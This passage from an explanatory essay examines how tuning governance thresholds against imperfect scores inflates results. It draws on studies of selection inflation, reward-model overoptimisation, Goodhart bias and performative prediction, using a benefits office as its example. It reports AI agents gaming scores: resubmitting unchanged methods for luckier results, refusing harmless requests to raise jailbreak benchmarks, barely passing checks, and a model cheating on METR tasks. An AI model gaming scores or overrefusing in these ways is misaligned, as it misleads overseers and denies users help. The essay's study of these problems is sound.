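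The difference in vacuous deferrals was also uncertain in normal conditions. The model deferred few cases under the written policy, so the 95% confidence interval for the change is wide, from 51 percentage points lower to 6 points higher (adjusted p = 0.162). The difference was statistically significant only when the researchers removed information from the cases. A second measure, which averages how informative the deferrals are, improved significantly in all conditions, but it includes the perfect scores for templates.

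When information was missing, this second measure rose from 0.766 to 0.852 under mechanical enforcement, while accuracy, measured as the correlation between the model's decisions and the correct ones, fell from 0.884 to 0.285. The researchers conclude that governance and task performance need separate measures, because governance quality can stay high while performance drops. That advice is sensible, but the scoring probably explains part of the result. Less complete cases trigger more template deferrals, which raise the governance score. The researchers also set the correct answers before they removed the information, so deferring a case for lack of documents can count as a mistake if the full case deserved approval.

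### A gain of 0.252 under two sets of rules

Even when an evaluation compares two safeguards on identical cases, it can also be unclear how much of the difference comes from the safeguards. Agbedo and Qu (2026), in *State-Machine Governance of Adaptive Enforcement*, studied what happens after an AI system recommends a change in network security policy. Their procedure is a *state machine*, meaning that the system is always in one of three states (Monitor, Alert or Enforce) and can move between them only if certain conditions hold. The procedure checks who is asking for the change and on what evidence, records the move, confirms that it took effect, and reverses it if it didn't.

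They ran 36 scripted scenarios twice, once with this procedure and once with a script imitating a human operator. Both versions of a scenario had the same starting state, data, AI recommendation and simulated equipment. The outcome was a score called Control, the plain average of four parts:

- traceability, or whether the records show how the system moved between states
- accountability, or whether they name who acted and on what evidence
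- completeness of the audit records
- reliable rollback, or whether any necessary reversal finished within 60 seconds

Mean Control was 0.720 for the scripted operator and 0.972 for the state machine, a difference of 0.252. The state machine scored higher in 26 scenarios, the operator in one, and they tied in nine. A result this lopsided is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

However, the two arrangements had different scoring rules. For the completeness of audit records, the state machine's score came from its last record, while the operator's score was an average over all its records. Suppose both had produced the same two records, the first with four of the seven required fields and the second with all seven. The state machine would have scored 1.00 and the operator 0.79. Agbedo and Qu therefore say that their comparison can't separate any effect of governance from the effect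 of the scoring.

They checked part of this problem by scoring the state machine's traceability with the operator's criterion for recording states and, separately, by dropping an extra requirement that applied only to the state machine. Neither change affected any result. But the other rules still differed between the two, so some of the 0.252 could still come from the scoring.

They also recalculated the result with 286 different sets of weights for the four parts. The difference ranged from 0.056, with all the weight on rollback, to 0.500, with all the weight on traceability. Resampling the 36 scenarios 20,000 times gave an interval from 0.170 to 0.331. These are useful checks on the weights and the mix of scenarios, but every recalculation used the same underlying scores, so, as Agbedo and Qu acknowledge, these checks can't resolve the difference in scoring rules.

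The score for reliable rollback also has a validity problem. Scenarios that needed no reversal got full marks, so the high averages (0.917 and 0.972) come mostly from cases that did not test rollback. Each arrangement had four scenarios with a timed reversal, and the operator finished in time in one of them and the state machine in three. Four trials are too few to say how reliable either one is.

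In the one scenario that favoured the operator, someone tried to move the system from Alert to Enforce without authentication. The state machine correctly refused but kept no record of the refusal, and it scored 0.250 to the operator's 0.714. An engineer tuning the system to raise Control could make it record refusals, which would be a real improvement. Letting the attempt through and recording it might also raise the score, so the engineer would have to look at the case itself to tell the good repair from the dangerous one.

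### Tuning without outcome evidence

A complete ban on tuning to a score with poor construct validity would not solve the problem, because the benefits office still has to set the gate to some threshold. If it keeps the vendor's default of 80, it is relying on a number that nobody has calibrated for its files.

Bhatia and Neuman do not propose such a ban, and neither does Anthropic. Bhatia and Neuman expect systems to use thresholds on uncertain scores, and Anthropic wants developers to validate their graders first. The more defensible version of this view allows tuning if the office has some evidence about outcomes, such as caseworkers' comparisons of summaries with files. It rules out presenting a tuned threshold as sound when the only evidence is the score itself.

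To choose a threshold, the office only needs to know whether the judge model's error differs between thresholds, since an equal error cancels out. It could have caseworkers rate a sample of summaries from each of the leading thresholds and compare the size of the judge's error at each one.

| Threshold | Judge model's mean score | Caseworkers' mean rating | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 88 | 74 | 14 |
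| 80 | 87 | 79 | 8 |

In this invented example, the office would have chosen 70 based on the judge model's score, although 80 is five points better by the caseworkers' ratings.

The claim that tuning is secondary is less convincing, because tuning often determines how much harm a flaw does. A refusal rate is a crude but somewhat informative way to compare models that nobody has tuned for it. It becomes dangerous once a developer can choose a setting that refuses everything. Similarly, the perfect scores for templates would matter much less if no bank tuned its rules on them. A measure's construct validity can therefore get worse as people search for settings that score well on it.

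Fixing the measure wouldn't remove selection inflation either, since that occurs even when the judge model is perfectly accurate. It still makes sense for the office to check validity first, because separating the data carefully helps little if the score measures the wrong thing. But once the measure is reasonably good, the office also needs untouched files.

### When every available measure is weak

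Some offices won't have a good measure available. Evaluators and researchers interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) thought this was common for AI systems. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said it was very difficult to ensure that results are informative beyond the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said evaluations get less accurate as systems become more complex.

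One objection to blaming the metric is that an imperfect estimate is better than none, and Bhatia and Neuman largely agree. They argue that a system should report an intent score even though nobody can formally validate it, because an openly uncertain estimate shows the user the uncertainty that the word "verified" would hide.

However, they also argue that a bare score can be worse than no score when one company passes it to another. The conversation and reasoning behind the score stay with the first company, and engineers at the second tend to treat it as a fact. With no score, they would realise they had to judge for themselves. Something similar can happen inside the benefits office when the team that sets the threshold sends the board an 87 on its own. The board could use the number better if it came with a list of the judge model's known blind spots and a few of the worst summaries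 the model had passed.

Whether a weak score is good enough also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a correct action brings a benefit B and a wrong one causes a loss L. Acting is worthwhile on average if the probability of being correct exceeds L / (L + B). For an action that is easy to reverse, L might equal B, so the probability must exceed 50%. If the loss is 19 times the benefit, it must exceed 95%.

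Now suppose actions scored as 95% likely to be correct are actually correct 85% of the time. Over 100 reversible actions, the office gains 85B and loses 15B, a net gain of 70B. Over 100 actions where each mistake loses 19B, it gains 85B and loses 285B, a net loss of 200B. This supports Bhatia and Neuman's advice to tie the threshold mainly to reversibility, at least if irreversible mistakes are also the ones that do the most harm.

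At the benefits office, a poor summary does little damage if it only leads a caseworker to ask for another letter, but it can do much more if it leads the office to stop someone's payments. An office that can't improve its judge model could therefore use the gate when the only likely result is a request for another letter, and have caseworkers read the whole file when payments could be stopped.

If a system can undo most errors automatically, developers may be tempted to lower the threshold so that it interrupts users less often. Bhatia and Neuman suggest that every reversal should count permanently against the reputation of the agent that caused it, even if nobody was harmed. They present the temptation as a hypothesis and haven't yet measured it in real systems.

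## How much searching does damage

People who would ban tuning on a guarding metric and people who would allow it partly disagree about how much searching it takes to spoil a score. If choosing one threshold out of nine is far too weak a search to do so, a ban that makes sense for training may be pointless for thresholds. Several experiments have measured how searches of different strengths affect a score, but none of them tuned a governance setting.

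### Choosing and certifying on the same cases

Machine-learning textbooks forbid choosing hyperparameters, the settings that control how a model trains, on the same data used to report the model's accuracy. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of breaking this rule. They trained 36,000 models, covering five classification tasks, eight architectures (model designs) per task, 30 runs per architecture, and 30 randomly drawn configurations per run.

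Each run had its own random split of the data into a training set and two scoring sets. One rule kept the configuration with the highest accuracy on the first scoring set. A second rule kept the configuration with the highest accuracy on the second scoring set. The researchers then compared the two choices on the second set:

gap = (accuracy of the configuration chosen on the second set) − (accuracy of the configuration chosen on the first set)

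The first rule uses one set for tuning and the other for validation. The second rule uses the same cases to choose and certify a configuration, as the benefits office did with its 500 files. The gap can't be negative, because the second rule selects whichever of the 30 configurations scores highest on the certification cases. If the two scoring sets are the same size, both rules pick equally good configurations on average, so the average gap equals the average selection inflation.

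The table covers three of the tasks: MNIST-1D (simple signals based on handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and MRPC (sentence pairs that may or may not mean the same thing). Gaps and standard deviations are in percentage points of accuracy, and the ranges cover the eight architectures.

| Task | Examples available | Runs with no gap | Mean gap | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
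| MNIST-1D | 4,000 | 41.2% | 0.72 to 1.56 | 1.76 to 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 48.3% | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.21 to 0.29 |
| MRPC | 4,076 | 12.9% | 0.99 to 1.58 | 1.21 to 1.41 |

The inflation was statistically significant for every architecture on every task, and on MNIST-1D and MRPC about three configurations were enough to produce it. But it was small. In 20 of the 24 combinations of task and architecture in the table, the mean gap was smaller than the standard deviation between runs, so a different split of the data would typically have changed the accuracy by more.

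In nearly all the runs with no gap, both rules chose the same configuration. This happens when one configuration is so clearly better than the rest that luck can't change the winner. In the earlier example with pass rates, the 20 configurations were equally good, so luck alone decided the winner. MRPC is closer to that case because its scoring sets are small and training on it is noisy. Its average gap was about ten times the gap on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 has 15 times as many examples, but that alone would explain only about a factor of four.

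A larger random search made little difference. When the researchers reran one MNIST-1D architecture with 100 configurations per run and larger scoring sets, 53% of runs had no gap, compared with 57% before.

Fregonara and colleagues also ranked the architectures under each rule. The rules gave identical rankings on MNIST-1D and on CIFAR-10. On MRPC, two adjacent architectures swapped places, with accuracies only 0.30 points apart. They conclude that tuning on the reporting data rarely changes which model wins, and they encourage researchers who do it to disclose it.

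That conclusion depends on every developer tuning on the reporting data. When both were tuned on separate data, a VGG network reached 93.58% on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet reached 93.61%. Tuning on the reporting data raised the VGG's score to 93.71%, which would have put it ahead if the ResNet's developer had still used separate data. A vendor that tunes its gate on a buyer's acceptance files could gain a similar advantage over a rival that doesn't.

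Rankings are also of limited use to an oversight board, which needs to know how good its one gate is. For that purpose, comparing selection inflation with noise slightly understates the problem. Noise averages out over several reports because it raises a score as often as it lowers it, but selection inflation only raises it. On the image and signal tasks, the mean gap was roughly half the standard deviation between runs. With inflation of that size, a gate whose true quality is exactly at the pass mark would pass about 69% of the time rather than 50%.

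Even so, the study mostly supports allowing light tuning. Its gaps of up to about 1.5 points on the smaller tasks are similar to the 1.1-point limit for a single threshold on 500 files and the overstatement of about two points for the depression questionnaire. These estimates come from quite different methods, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that luck does little harm when the search is short.

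The study can't settle the dispute about the metric itself, because it measures accuracy against labels that it treats as the truth and so contains no proxy gap. If a tenth of the labels had been wrong in the same way in both scoring sets, the accuracies would have been misleading, but the gap between the two rules might hardly have changed. Random search is also a mild search method because it ignores earlier results. Fregonara and colleagues cite evidence that Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to pick the next trial, can overfit substantially. They also note that the problem may be worse when the outcome is a number rather than a category, and a fidelity score from 0 to 100 is a number.

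### Optimising against a proxy for a known truth

Measuring a proxy gap requires access to the truth, which people usually lack. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) got around this by defining the ratings of a large reward model, a model that rates answers, as correct. They used this *gold* model to compare pairs of answers, and trained much smaller *proxy* reward models on those comparisons. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

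They optimised in two ways, by best-of-n selection and by reinforcement learning. In both cases the gold score first rose and later fell as they pushed harder on the proxy. The curves are simple functions of d, the square root of the KL distance between the optimised model and the original:

- best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

Here α roughly reflects how much the optimisation helps at first, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's flaws cancel the benefit. Both depend on the proxy. The researchers guessed the best-of-n formula from samples of up to 1,000 answers, then found that it also fit samples of up to 60,000.

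These formulas allow a rough comparison of how far each method can go past its peak before the gain is lost. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that d, which is four times the KL distance. Suppose the peak is at the best of 20 answers, a KL distance of about 2.0. The gain is then lost at a KL distance of about 8.2, which takes nearly 10,000 answers, so someone using best-of-n can overshoot the peak by a large factor before doing worse than with no selection.

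Under reinforcement learning, the gain disappears when d reaches e, or about 2.7, times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty the KL distance grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d, its square root, grows roughly in proportion to the steps. A developer who trains for about 2.7 times the best number of steps would therefore lose the whole gain. This supports the claim that selection is milder than training, at least for these models. Selecting from a long list can still do harm, because the gain starts to shrink well before it disappears.

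If the proxy's only flaw had been independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would have kept rising with the proxy score, as fidelity did in the earlier example with normal errors. Gao and colleagues attribute its fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Choosing among moderate thresholds is less likely to cause this, since it only changes which existing drafts go out. Rewording the agent's instructions is closer to what they studied because it creates new kinds of drafts.

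Gao and colleagues also tested a *KL penalty*, which lowers a model's reward as it moves away from its starting point. Developers choose the weight of the penalty, and it is much like a governance setting because it is partly meant to stop the model from exploiting the proxy. At the same KL distance, runs with a penalty reached higher proxy scores than runs without one, but their gold scores were not measurably better. The penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training earlier. A team that used the proxy score to compare penalty weights at the same KL distance would therefore conclude that the safeguard worked, when it had only widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to other training settings.

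Their experiment probably understates the problem in one respect. The proxies were trained on the gold model's labels, so they could be wrong only where they failed to learn what it rewards. In practice, the people who supply the labels can also be wrong about what they want.

### What later experiments changed

The curves have held up fairly well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard, the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. In the same study, correcting for answer length, which models commonly exploit, didn't reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse. This suggests that removing one known flaw from a score can leave plenty of others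 to exploit.

The finding about the penalty also held in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), which trained an 8-billion-parameter model against a judge model with penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. A stronger judge found similar exploitation at every weight. Two experiments don't prove that such penalties never help, but they are a good reason to check a penalty weight against something other than the score the penalty protects.

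Developers can also retrain the proxy on fresh human verdicts as they go. Gao and colleagues calculated that, under some simplifying assumptions, k rounds of retraining would raise the final gold score in proportion to the logarithm of k. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from two to four. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes later work with a similar conclusion, that retraining slows overoptimisation but brings smaller gains each time.

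The largest addition concerns the amount of data. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better gold scores and less overoptimisation, but they found no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, answers have independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers is relevant to any one prompt. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the average gain in true quality is at most

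σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The data limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. The comparisons provide no information about any other answer, so no method can do better than picking the best relevant answer among those 2M. Once K reaches ln(1 + 2pM), further optimisation can't raise this limit.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

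The useful KL budget grows only logarithmically with the data. If 1 + 2pM rises from a thousand to a million, the budget doubles and the highest possible gain rises by about 41%. But the KL distance of best-of-n selection is itself roughly the logarithm of n, so the number of candidates at which the limit stops rising grows in direct proportion to the data. (For the gain that the researchers prove is achievable, the useful number of candidates grows more slowly, as the square root of the data.) For a gate, this suggests that the length of the list matters mainly in relation to the number of cases. Fifty configurations may be a lot for 200 files but very few for 20,000.

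This again assumes that the comparisons reflect true quality, so more scores from a flawed judge model wouldn't make a longer search any safer.

### Agents that search for two days

The benefits office's staff would probably tire of comparing settings after a few dozen trials. An AI agent can cheaply run hundreds and use every result to plan the next. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports what happened when agents at Anthropic searched for ways to make other models safer. A second version has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

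The study covers ten failures, such as deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained a small open model with it for about 30 minutes, received the model's scores and posted them for the other four agents to build on. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for the study's human researchers.

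Three to five benchmarks defined the score for each failure. On each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

The shares were combined with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero. Using the geometric mean is therefore similar to requiring a minimum on every measure.

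The researchers withheld two measures from the agents. One was a held-out benchmark for each failure, which the operating system prevented the agents from accessing. The other was Petri, an auditing tool in which one model generates situations that might lead the trained model to misbehave, and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10.

For each of the ten failures, the method with the highest score also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The researchers then used that benchmark to decide which of the leading methods to test further. They acknowledged that it could therefore no longer certify the chosen methods, so they relied on Petri, which they had not used to choose them. On Petri, the chosen methods were safer than the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

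This is good evidence against the strictest view, because the agents searched far harder than anyone would search for a threshold and the improvement still appeared on a reserved metric. The score itself was less reliable. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. But Chen and colleagues point out that the agents' figure is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and that the humans had no chance to revise their ideas.

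For two failures, the researchers also used Petri to audit methods from different positions on the leaderboard.

| Method audited | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Higher, at the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Moving from the bottom of the ranking to the middle brought nearly all of the improvement. Above the middle, the agents mostly raised their scores with little further improvement. On deception, the lowest-ranked method did worse than no training, although its score was slightly positive. Chen and colleagues treat the flattening as an open question, because four methods per failure are too few to show whether the gains stop or continue slowly. If the flattening is real, an office could stop a search early and lose very little fidelity.

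The search also exposed some selection inflation. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and 26 of those were unchanged methods that an agent had resubmitted in the hope of a luckier score. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one flagged method reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun. Staff could easily do the same without meaning to cheat, for example by rescoring a gate because the first result looked wrong.

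All of this concerns failures that people already know how to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research lacks such measures, and that automated work on hard-to-supervise tasks could contain systematic errors that neither humans nor agents notice. Chen and colleagues accept this limit.

### The same search on a single benchmark

The results were much worse when the agents had only one benchmark to improve. In a test on prompt injection (instructions hidden in a document), the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark the agents could see. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other, so the model became less safe by that measure.

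Luck can't easily explain the 70.9%. The study's benchmarks have about 200 test cases on average. Suppose the untrained model scored 50% and the agents tried 150 useless methods. The luckiest method would probably gain nine or ten percentage points, less than a fifth of the gap. The method had presumably learned something real about that benchmark, and its gain would probably have held on fresh cases of the same kind. People who blame the metric describe this situation, and carefully separating tuning and validation data would not have detected it.

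A larger test with jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model into helping with something harmful, had the same outcome. Three teams of agents each improved their score on a different benchmark, but the average change on benchmarks that a team hadn't seen was close to zero. The agents also found that refusing more requests raises the score. On one benchmark, the methods that failed a separate check for needless refusals closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. In the worst case, a model complied with only 6% of harmless requests, which is close to the invented example, in the discussion of construct validity, of a developer who maximises a refusal rate by refusing everything.

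Whether a search does damage depends on what it is scored against as well as its length. In the main experiment, roughly 150 methods scored on several different benchmarks produced lasting improvements, but most of the improvements from similar agents scored on a single benchmark did not last.

### Winners at the edge of what a check allows

An organisation may try to control a search by adding a pass-or-fail check on something else it cares about. Chen and colleagues did this with three tests of general ability, and rejected a method only if the trained model was clearly worse on one of them. All ten reported methods passed, yet all ten models scored lower on the instruction-following test than before training, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The test used 200 prompts, so the check couldn't reliably detect a drop of less than roughly 11 to 13 points.

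If training had no effect on how well the models follow instructions, all ten scores would fall by chance about once in a thousand times. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that because every model answered the same prompts, but the methods probably made the models worse at following instructions. Each loss was too small for the check to detect individually.

A strong search can make this worse by finding methods that use up the whole allowance. In a separate week-long experiment, twelve agents improved a 32-billion-parameter model on ten kinds of behaviour at once, this time with Petri as the score. A check rejected any version that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original model. The best version that passed scored 21.61. Every version that scored higher failed the check, the highest of which scored 48.02. The winner barely passed, and in a similar experiment with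 a 72-billion-parameter model the winner passed by 0.001 on a ten-point scale.

Selection inflation can affect the check as well as the score, because a version that only just passes may have done so by luck. The benefits office could run into this if it looked for the threshold with the highest fidelity score that sends at most 10% of drafts to human rewriters. The chosen threshold would probably send almost exactly 10% on the tuning files and slightly more on new ones. The office should measure the share of rewrites again on validation data, and choose a stricter limit than it needs.

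### Keeping a search light

The evidence supports tuning on the score when the office has few settings, many cases and little feedback between trials. The office should count every gate the search could produce as a setting, not just the ones it expects to try. Each rule that staff can switch on or off doubles the number of possible gates.

The number of files needed depends on the score. Suppose the office compares 20 equally good configurations on separate batches and wants the winner's score to be inflated by less than one point on average. If the score is a pass rate of about 85%, each batch needs roughly 4,500 files. If it is a mean score with a standard deviation of eight points between summaries, each batch needs 225. Using the same files for every configuration would reduce both numbers. A point of pass rate and a point of mean score represent different amounts of fidelity, so the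 office should first decide how large an error would change the board's decision.

To limit feedback, staff can write down all the settings before scoring any, score each once, and keep the winner. If they later want to try another setting, they should certify the new choice on fresh files.

These precautions reduce the effect of luck but don't fix a bad metric. In the earlier example, where the judge model's scores had no relation to fidelity, trying nine thresholds was enough to find a useless gate. If the office gives the job to an agent, it also needs to limit the number of trials, because an agent that costs $4 an hour can run many more than nine for little money.

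## Whether the governed system adapts to the score

Keeping a search short limits the effect of luck only if new cases resemble the old ones. The benefits office chose its threshold from 500 drafts that the agent wrote before the gate existed. Once the gate is running, the agent's engineers and the staff who rewrite its drafts have reasons to behave differently, and the agent's own behaviour might change too. People and systems can respond to a rule without any training, so the safety of tuning a threshold is disputed, even though the fact that a threshold trains nothing suggests that tuning one is fairly safe.

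Economists have studied this for longer than AI researchers have, because people often change their behaviour when a rule affects their money.

### Borrowing to look thrifty

Suppose a lender wants to predict how reliably applicants will repay a loan. It fits a scoring rule to past applicants, who didn't know that savings mattered, and the rule adds two points to an applicant's score for every £1,000 in savings. New applicants know the rule, and they can raise their balance for a week by borrowing from relatives. If an applicant borrows an amount a, in thousands of pounds, the nuisance to them is (c/2)a², where c measures how hard it is to borrow and one unit of nuisance cancels out one point of score.

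With a slope of β points per thousand pounds, an applicant does best by borrowing β/c thousand pounds, which raises the score by β²/c points. If β is 2 and c is 4, the applicant borrows £500 and gains one point, but the nuisance of borrowing offsets half of that gain.

Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, extend this to rules that use many characteristics. (The second author is the Goodhart of Goodhart's law.) They call the overstatement *Goodhart bias*. If every characteristic is equally hard to manipulate and costs rise with the square of the change, then

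Goodhart bias = (sum of the squared slopes) / c.

The predictions are too high by an amount that grows with the square of the weight the rule puts on each characteristic and shrinks as manipulation gets harder. Halving the lender's slope to one point would cut the bias from one point to a quarter of a point.

This matters for tuning because statisticians often shrink slopes on purpose. *Ridge regression* penalises large slopes so that a rule fits fewer chance patterns. The statistician chooses the strength of the penalty, commonly by trying several values and keeping the one with the smallest error on past cases held back from the fitting. The office chose its threshold in much the same way.

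Let t be the sum of squared slopes that the penalty allows. If the predictions were right on average before anyone manipulated them, the expected squared error on new applicants is

error without manipulation + (t/c)².

Past data show only the error that arises without manipulation. Suppose a light penalty allows a slope of 2 and has an error of 10.0 on past cases, while a tight penalty allows a slope of 1 and has an error of 10.5. The lender would choose the light penalty. With c = 4, manipulation adds 1.0 to the error of the light penalty and only 0.06 to that of the tight one, so the tight penalty has the lower total error. Holding back more past cases wouldn't help, because nobody in them was manipulating anything. As Hennessy and Goodhart put it, standard cross-validation fails to detect Goodhart bias.

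A lender that knows c can do better by keeping the light penalty and subtracting one point from everyone's prediction. This brings the error back to 10.0, so manipulation changes the best penalty only if nobody corrects for it directly. If the cost depends on the percentage by which applicants inflate their savings, people with larger savings inflate them by larger amounts, and the lender has to lower the slope instead, in this case from 2 to about 1.46. An applicant with £10,000 would then report about £13,660 and receive 20 points, the same as a truthful applicant with £10,000 would have received under the old slope.

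Hennessy and Goodhart derive a general procedure from these cases. For each candidate rule, the statistician works out how people would respond to it, changes the past data accordingly, and then picks the rule that does best on the changed data. This is difficult because the statistician has to know how hard manipulation is. The benefits office could roughly estimate this by asking its engineers to spend a day raising the judge model's scores on a trial copy of the agent, without making the summaries more faithful. A gain of ten points within the first few hours would mean that manipulation is easy.

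In the simple version, every applicant gains one point, so the lender still ranks them correctly. That stops being true if some applicants have richer relatives than others. Frankel and Kartik, in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), study a setting in which data become less informative as decisions depend on them more strongly. They conclude that the decision-maker should commit in advance to using the data less than would seem best afterwards. Data that applicants haven't manipulated are informative, so without this commitment the lender would be tempted to rely on them fully, and applicants who expected that would manipulate them.

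### An audit rate that tunes itself to zero

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the problem a more general form. They call a prediction *performative* if acting on it influences the outcome that it was meant to predict. The central quantity is the *performative risk*, which *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) states compactly:

performative risk of θ = average loss of θ over cases drawn from D(θ).

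Here θ is a model or a setting, and D(θ) is the mix of cases that arises once θ is in force. The risk of a setting is its average loss on the cases it brings about. Ordinary tuning ignores how a setting changes the cases, because it compares every candidate on the same past cases.

A setting is *performatively stable* if no other setting would do better on the cases it produces. It is *performatively optimal* if no other setting would have lower risk when each is judged on the cases it would itself produce. If an office retunes its gate every month and finds nothing to change, its setting is stable but not necessarily optimal.

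The difference can be large. For example, the benefits office might set the number of summaries it audits each week. Caseworkers flag summaries that look doubtful, and careful flagging makes each audit more useful. If each audit brings a benefit of z and θ audits cost θ²/2, the net benefit is zθ − θ²/2, which is highest for a given z when θ = z. But caseworkers flag carefully only if they see that someone follows up, so in this example z = 0.8θ.

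With ten audits a week, z is 8 and the net benefit is 30. The office calculates that eight audits would bring 32, so it cuts the number to eight. Caseworkers notice and flag less carefully, so z falls to 6.4 and the net benefit is 19.2 instead of 32. The office then calculates that it should run 6.4 audits, and repeating the process moves the number towards zero. Each cut would be correct if caseworkers didn't respond. The setting is stable at zero audits, where the net benefit is lower than at any other audit rate.

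*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) contains a toy example with the same outcome, in which methods that search for a stable point converge to the setting with the highest performative risk. But Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining converges to a stable point with nearly minimal loss if, roughly, the response is weak enough. For example, if caseworkers' care rose by only 0.3 for each additional audit, cutting the audits to zero would be the right decision, and retuning would lead to it.

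This framework has the advantage of not requiring knowledge of what people want. According to *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), it makes assumptions about how smoothly behaviour changes, whereas other models describe each person's goals and costs. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a form of retraining that avoids large changes between updates. In the audit example, smaller changes would only slow the decline.

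### Simulated voters in Cardano

One ambitious plan for tuning governance settings concerns voters rather than AI agents. Cardano is a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. Holders of its currency, ADA, can vote on its rules and on the use of a treasury worth about $235 million. Most participants delegate their votes to representatives. The system has about 30 adjustable values, including the share of votes a proposal needs and the deposit its proposer must lock up, currently 100,000 ADA, or about $16,000.

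*Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (Talmon and Elem, 2026) fully specifies this system as of July 2026 and proposes optimising its settings in simulation. Simulated voters would act under each configuration of thresholds, deposits and other values, and a search would look for configurations that do well on several objectives, such as security, speed, participation and *representational accuracy*. This last objective measures how closely decisions match what a direct vote would have decided. It is in effect a fidelity score, because it stands for how faithfully the system follows what voters want.

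The simulated voters would be fitted to recorded behavior. Between September 2024 and August 2025, 94.3% of 220,784 delegators never changed their representative. Talmon and Elem treat this as inertia and suggest setting a "commitment factor" s to match. In their basic model, when a representative appears whose views are closer to the voter's by g, the voter switches with probability (1 − s)gˢ. If g is 0.5, that probability is about 5% when s is 0.9 and about 35% when s is 0.5.

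The parameter s describes how people behaved under the old rules. Some of the 94.3% may have been satisfied with their representative, and others may have forgotten that they had one. If delegations lapsed every year unless people renewed them, satisfied voters would renew and forgetful ones would drop out or choose again. A simulation that kept s at 0.9 for everyone would miss this difference. Talmon and Elem want to study mandatory redelegation, among other measures, and it is meant to change the behaviour the model was fitted to.

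A stricter threshold could also backfire. Holders have delegated only about 15.7% of all ADA for governance, and many proposals need 67% of the active votes, so a coalition with 10.5% of all ADA can win the representatives' vote. Raising the threshold to 75% should increase the share a coalition needs to 11.8%, making the system harder to capture. But if holders get frustrated that little passes and the delegated share falls below 14.0%, a coalition would need less ADA than it does now.

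Talmon and Elem's optimisation formula averages each configuration's results over a range of outside conditions, including participation. The range is the same for every configuration, whereas in a performative version it would depend on the configuration. Elsewhere they accept such a link, since they expect low participation to lower the effective threshold and put pressure on passive holders to delegate. They also propose replaying the first 50 ratified proposals under different thresholds. This is useful for counting how many would have passed, but it assumes that everyone would have proposed and voted in the same way.

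The plan allows for adaptation by including strategic voters and voters that learn. It also covers whether people could game an adjustable threshold by suppressing participation. Nobody has yet produced optimised thresholds from the plan, so there is no failure to report. Its weak point is evidence, because records from one set of rules reveal little about how people would act under another. Recalibrating the model as new votes come in would help, but this is a form of repeated retraining and could settle on rules that suit the habits those rules created. Changing one threshold slightly and observing the response before setting the others would give the simulation better data to fit.

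### A time horizon of 11, 71 or 270 hours

AI systems can respond to a scoring rule too, sometimes within a single test. The non-profit METR (2026) estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the human working time needed for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks in June 2026, it detected cheating more often than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard software.

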